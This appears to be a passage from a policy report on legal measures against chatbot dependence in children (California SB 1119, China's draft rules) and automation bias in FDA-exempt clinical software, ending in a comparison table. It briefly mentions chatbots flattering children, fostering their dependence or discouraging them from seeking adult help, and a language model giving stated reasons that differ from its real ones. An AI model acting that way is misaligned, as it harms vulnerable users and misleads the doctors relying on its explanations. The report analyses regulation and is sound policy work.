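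On 10 September 2026, California's Governor Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which will replace the existing duties towards minors with stricter ones. Companies must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children, according to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026). National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* lists default limits of one hour of continuous use and two hours a day. The default settings also turn off notifications and, with some exceptions for users of 16 and over, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. Only a parent can change these settings for a child.

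Time spent with a chatbot is easy to record, but it is a crude measure of dependence. A child who practises Spanish with a chatbot for 50 minutes a day may be less dependent than one who spends five minutes asking it whether to end a friendship. Turning off memory and notifications at least removes features that draw users back, but it could also make the chatbot less useful for practising Spanish.

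SB 1119 also requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from encouraging emotional dependence in children, using excessive praise or flattery with them, or discouraging them from seeking help from an adult. Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* reports that the law requires independent child safety audits. An auditor could test for flattery with a standard set of messages from simulated children, the way OpenAI already tests its models for responses that encourage emotional reliance. This test wouldn't require measuring how dependent users are, but someone would still have to decide how much praise is excessive.

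A public prosecutor can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. If a company negligently failed to apply the time limit to 10,000 children, it could owe up to $50 million. Families can also sue, but Mondaq's *CALIFORNIA OPENS THE COURTHOUSE DOOR* explains that the child must have suffered actual harm. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress", which the law does not define. A family would have to show that the violation caused the distress, which will be difficult if the child turned to the chatbot because they were already unhappy.

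A chatbot's conversations are the best evidence of what it encouraged, but they are also extremely private. In November 2026, 42 attorneys general opposed Character.AI's plan to auction its platform and the private chats from more than 21 million American accounts. More than 2.1 million of those accounts belonged to minors, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). The dispute did not involve the reminders that SB 243 requires, and there appear to have been no public enforcement cases under that law in its first 11 months.

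In December 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, proposed draft rules for human-like AI services that address dependence more directly. The draft would forbid providers from designing a service to replace social contact or make users dependent. It would require a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and an inspector could check for this reminder in the same way as for the Californian one. Providers would also have to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, and intervene if they found extreme emotions or addiction. The final wording may differ.

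This last duty is unusual because it would require measuring dependence itself, not just the time a person spends with the chatbot. The draft leaves the choice of measure to the provider, and an inaccurate one could lead to many mistaken interventions. Suppose a service has a million users, of whom 1% are dependent, and its software identifies 80% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of the others. The software would flag 8,000 dependent users and 49,500 who are not, so about six in seven interventions would be mistakes. The provider would also have to monitor the feelings of all one million users. A provider that wanted to avoid intervening could set the threshold so high that the software flagged hardly anyone, and an inspector would need an independent measure of dependence to show that this was wrong.

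### Software that advises American doctors

In the United States, whether medical software is regulated as a device depends partly on how much health professionals are meant to rely on it. In 2016 Congress exempted from medical device rules some software that advises health professionals. One condition is that professionals must be able to independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they aren't meant to rely mainly on the software. Software that analyses medical images or advises patients directly does not qualify. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains its interpretation of these conditions in guidance that is not legally binding.

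In its 2022 guidance, the FDA warned that people may rely too much on software (automation bias) when it gives a single answer instead of a list of options, or when they have little time to think. It therefore generally treated software that gives a single specific recommendation as a medical device. The FDA relaxed this position in January 2026, and now does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

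The change is partly reasonable, because padding a list with unsuitable treatments would not help a doctor. But the developer decides in advance when only one option is appropriate. If the software is wrong about that in a particular case, the doctor sees the wrong treatment and no alternative.

An inspector can check what the software shows the doctor, including the patient data behind a recommendation, the reasoning and the known limitations, but this does not show whether doctors read it. Most people in the experiment by Kim and colleagues never opened a source. A language model's stated reasons may also differ from the ones that produced its recommendation. Confirming that doctors can check a recommendation is therefore a weak substitute for measuring whether they do. Developers who rely on the exemption do not need the FDA's approval before they sell their software. In doubtful cases,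 the agency could ask for trials with planted errors, but developers would then have to do much of the work that the exemption was meant to spare them.

### The provisions side by side

| Provision | Who must do what | What an inspector could check | What stands in for a measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14(4)(b) | Providers enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias | Interface, instructions, test results | Awareness | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
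| AI Act, Article 26(2) | Deployers assign competent overseers and support them | Training, authority, workload records | Working conditions | Same dates |
| AI Act, Article 4 | Providers and deployers support staff's AI literacy | Courses and guidance | Teaching offered | In force, weakened in July 2026 |
| California, SB 243 | Companies remind minors that the chatbot is AI and to take breaks | Whether reminders appear | Three hours of use | In force since January 2026; replacement for minors signed |
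| California, SB 1119 | Companies limit children's use and take measures against flattery and dependence | Settings, audits, test conversations | Time and the chatbot's wording | Signed in September 2026 |
| China, draft rules | Providers remind users to pause, assess dependence and intervene | Reminders, records of interventions | Two hours of use and the provider's own assessment | Draft published in December 2025 |
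| US, FDA guidance | Developers let professionals review the basis for advice if they want the exemption | Screens, labelling, stated reasons | Opportunity to check | Relaxed in January 2026; not binding |
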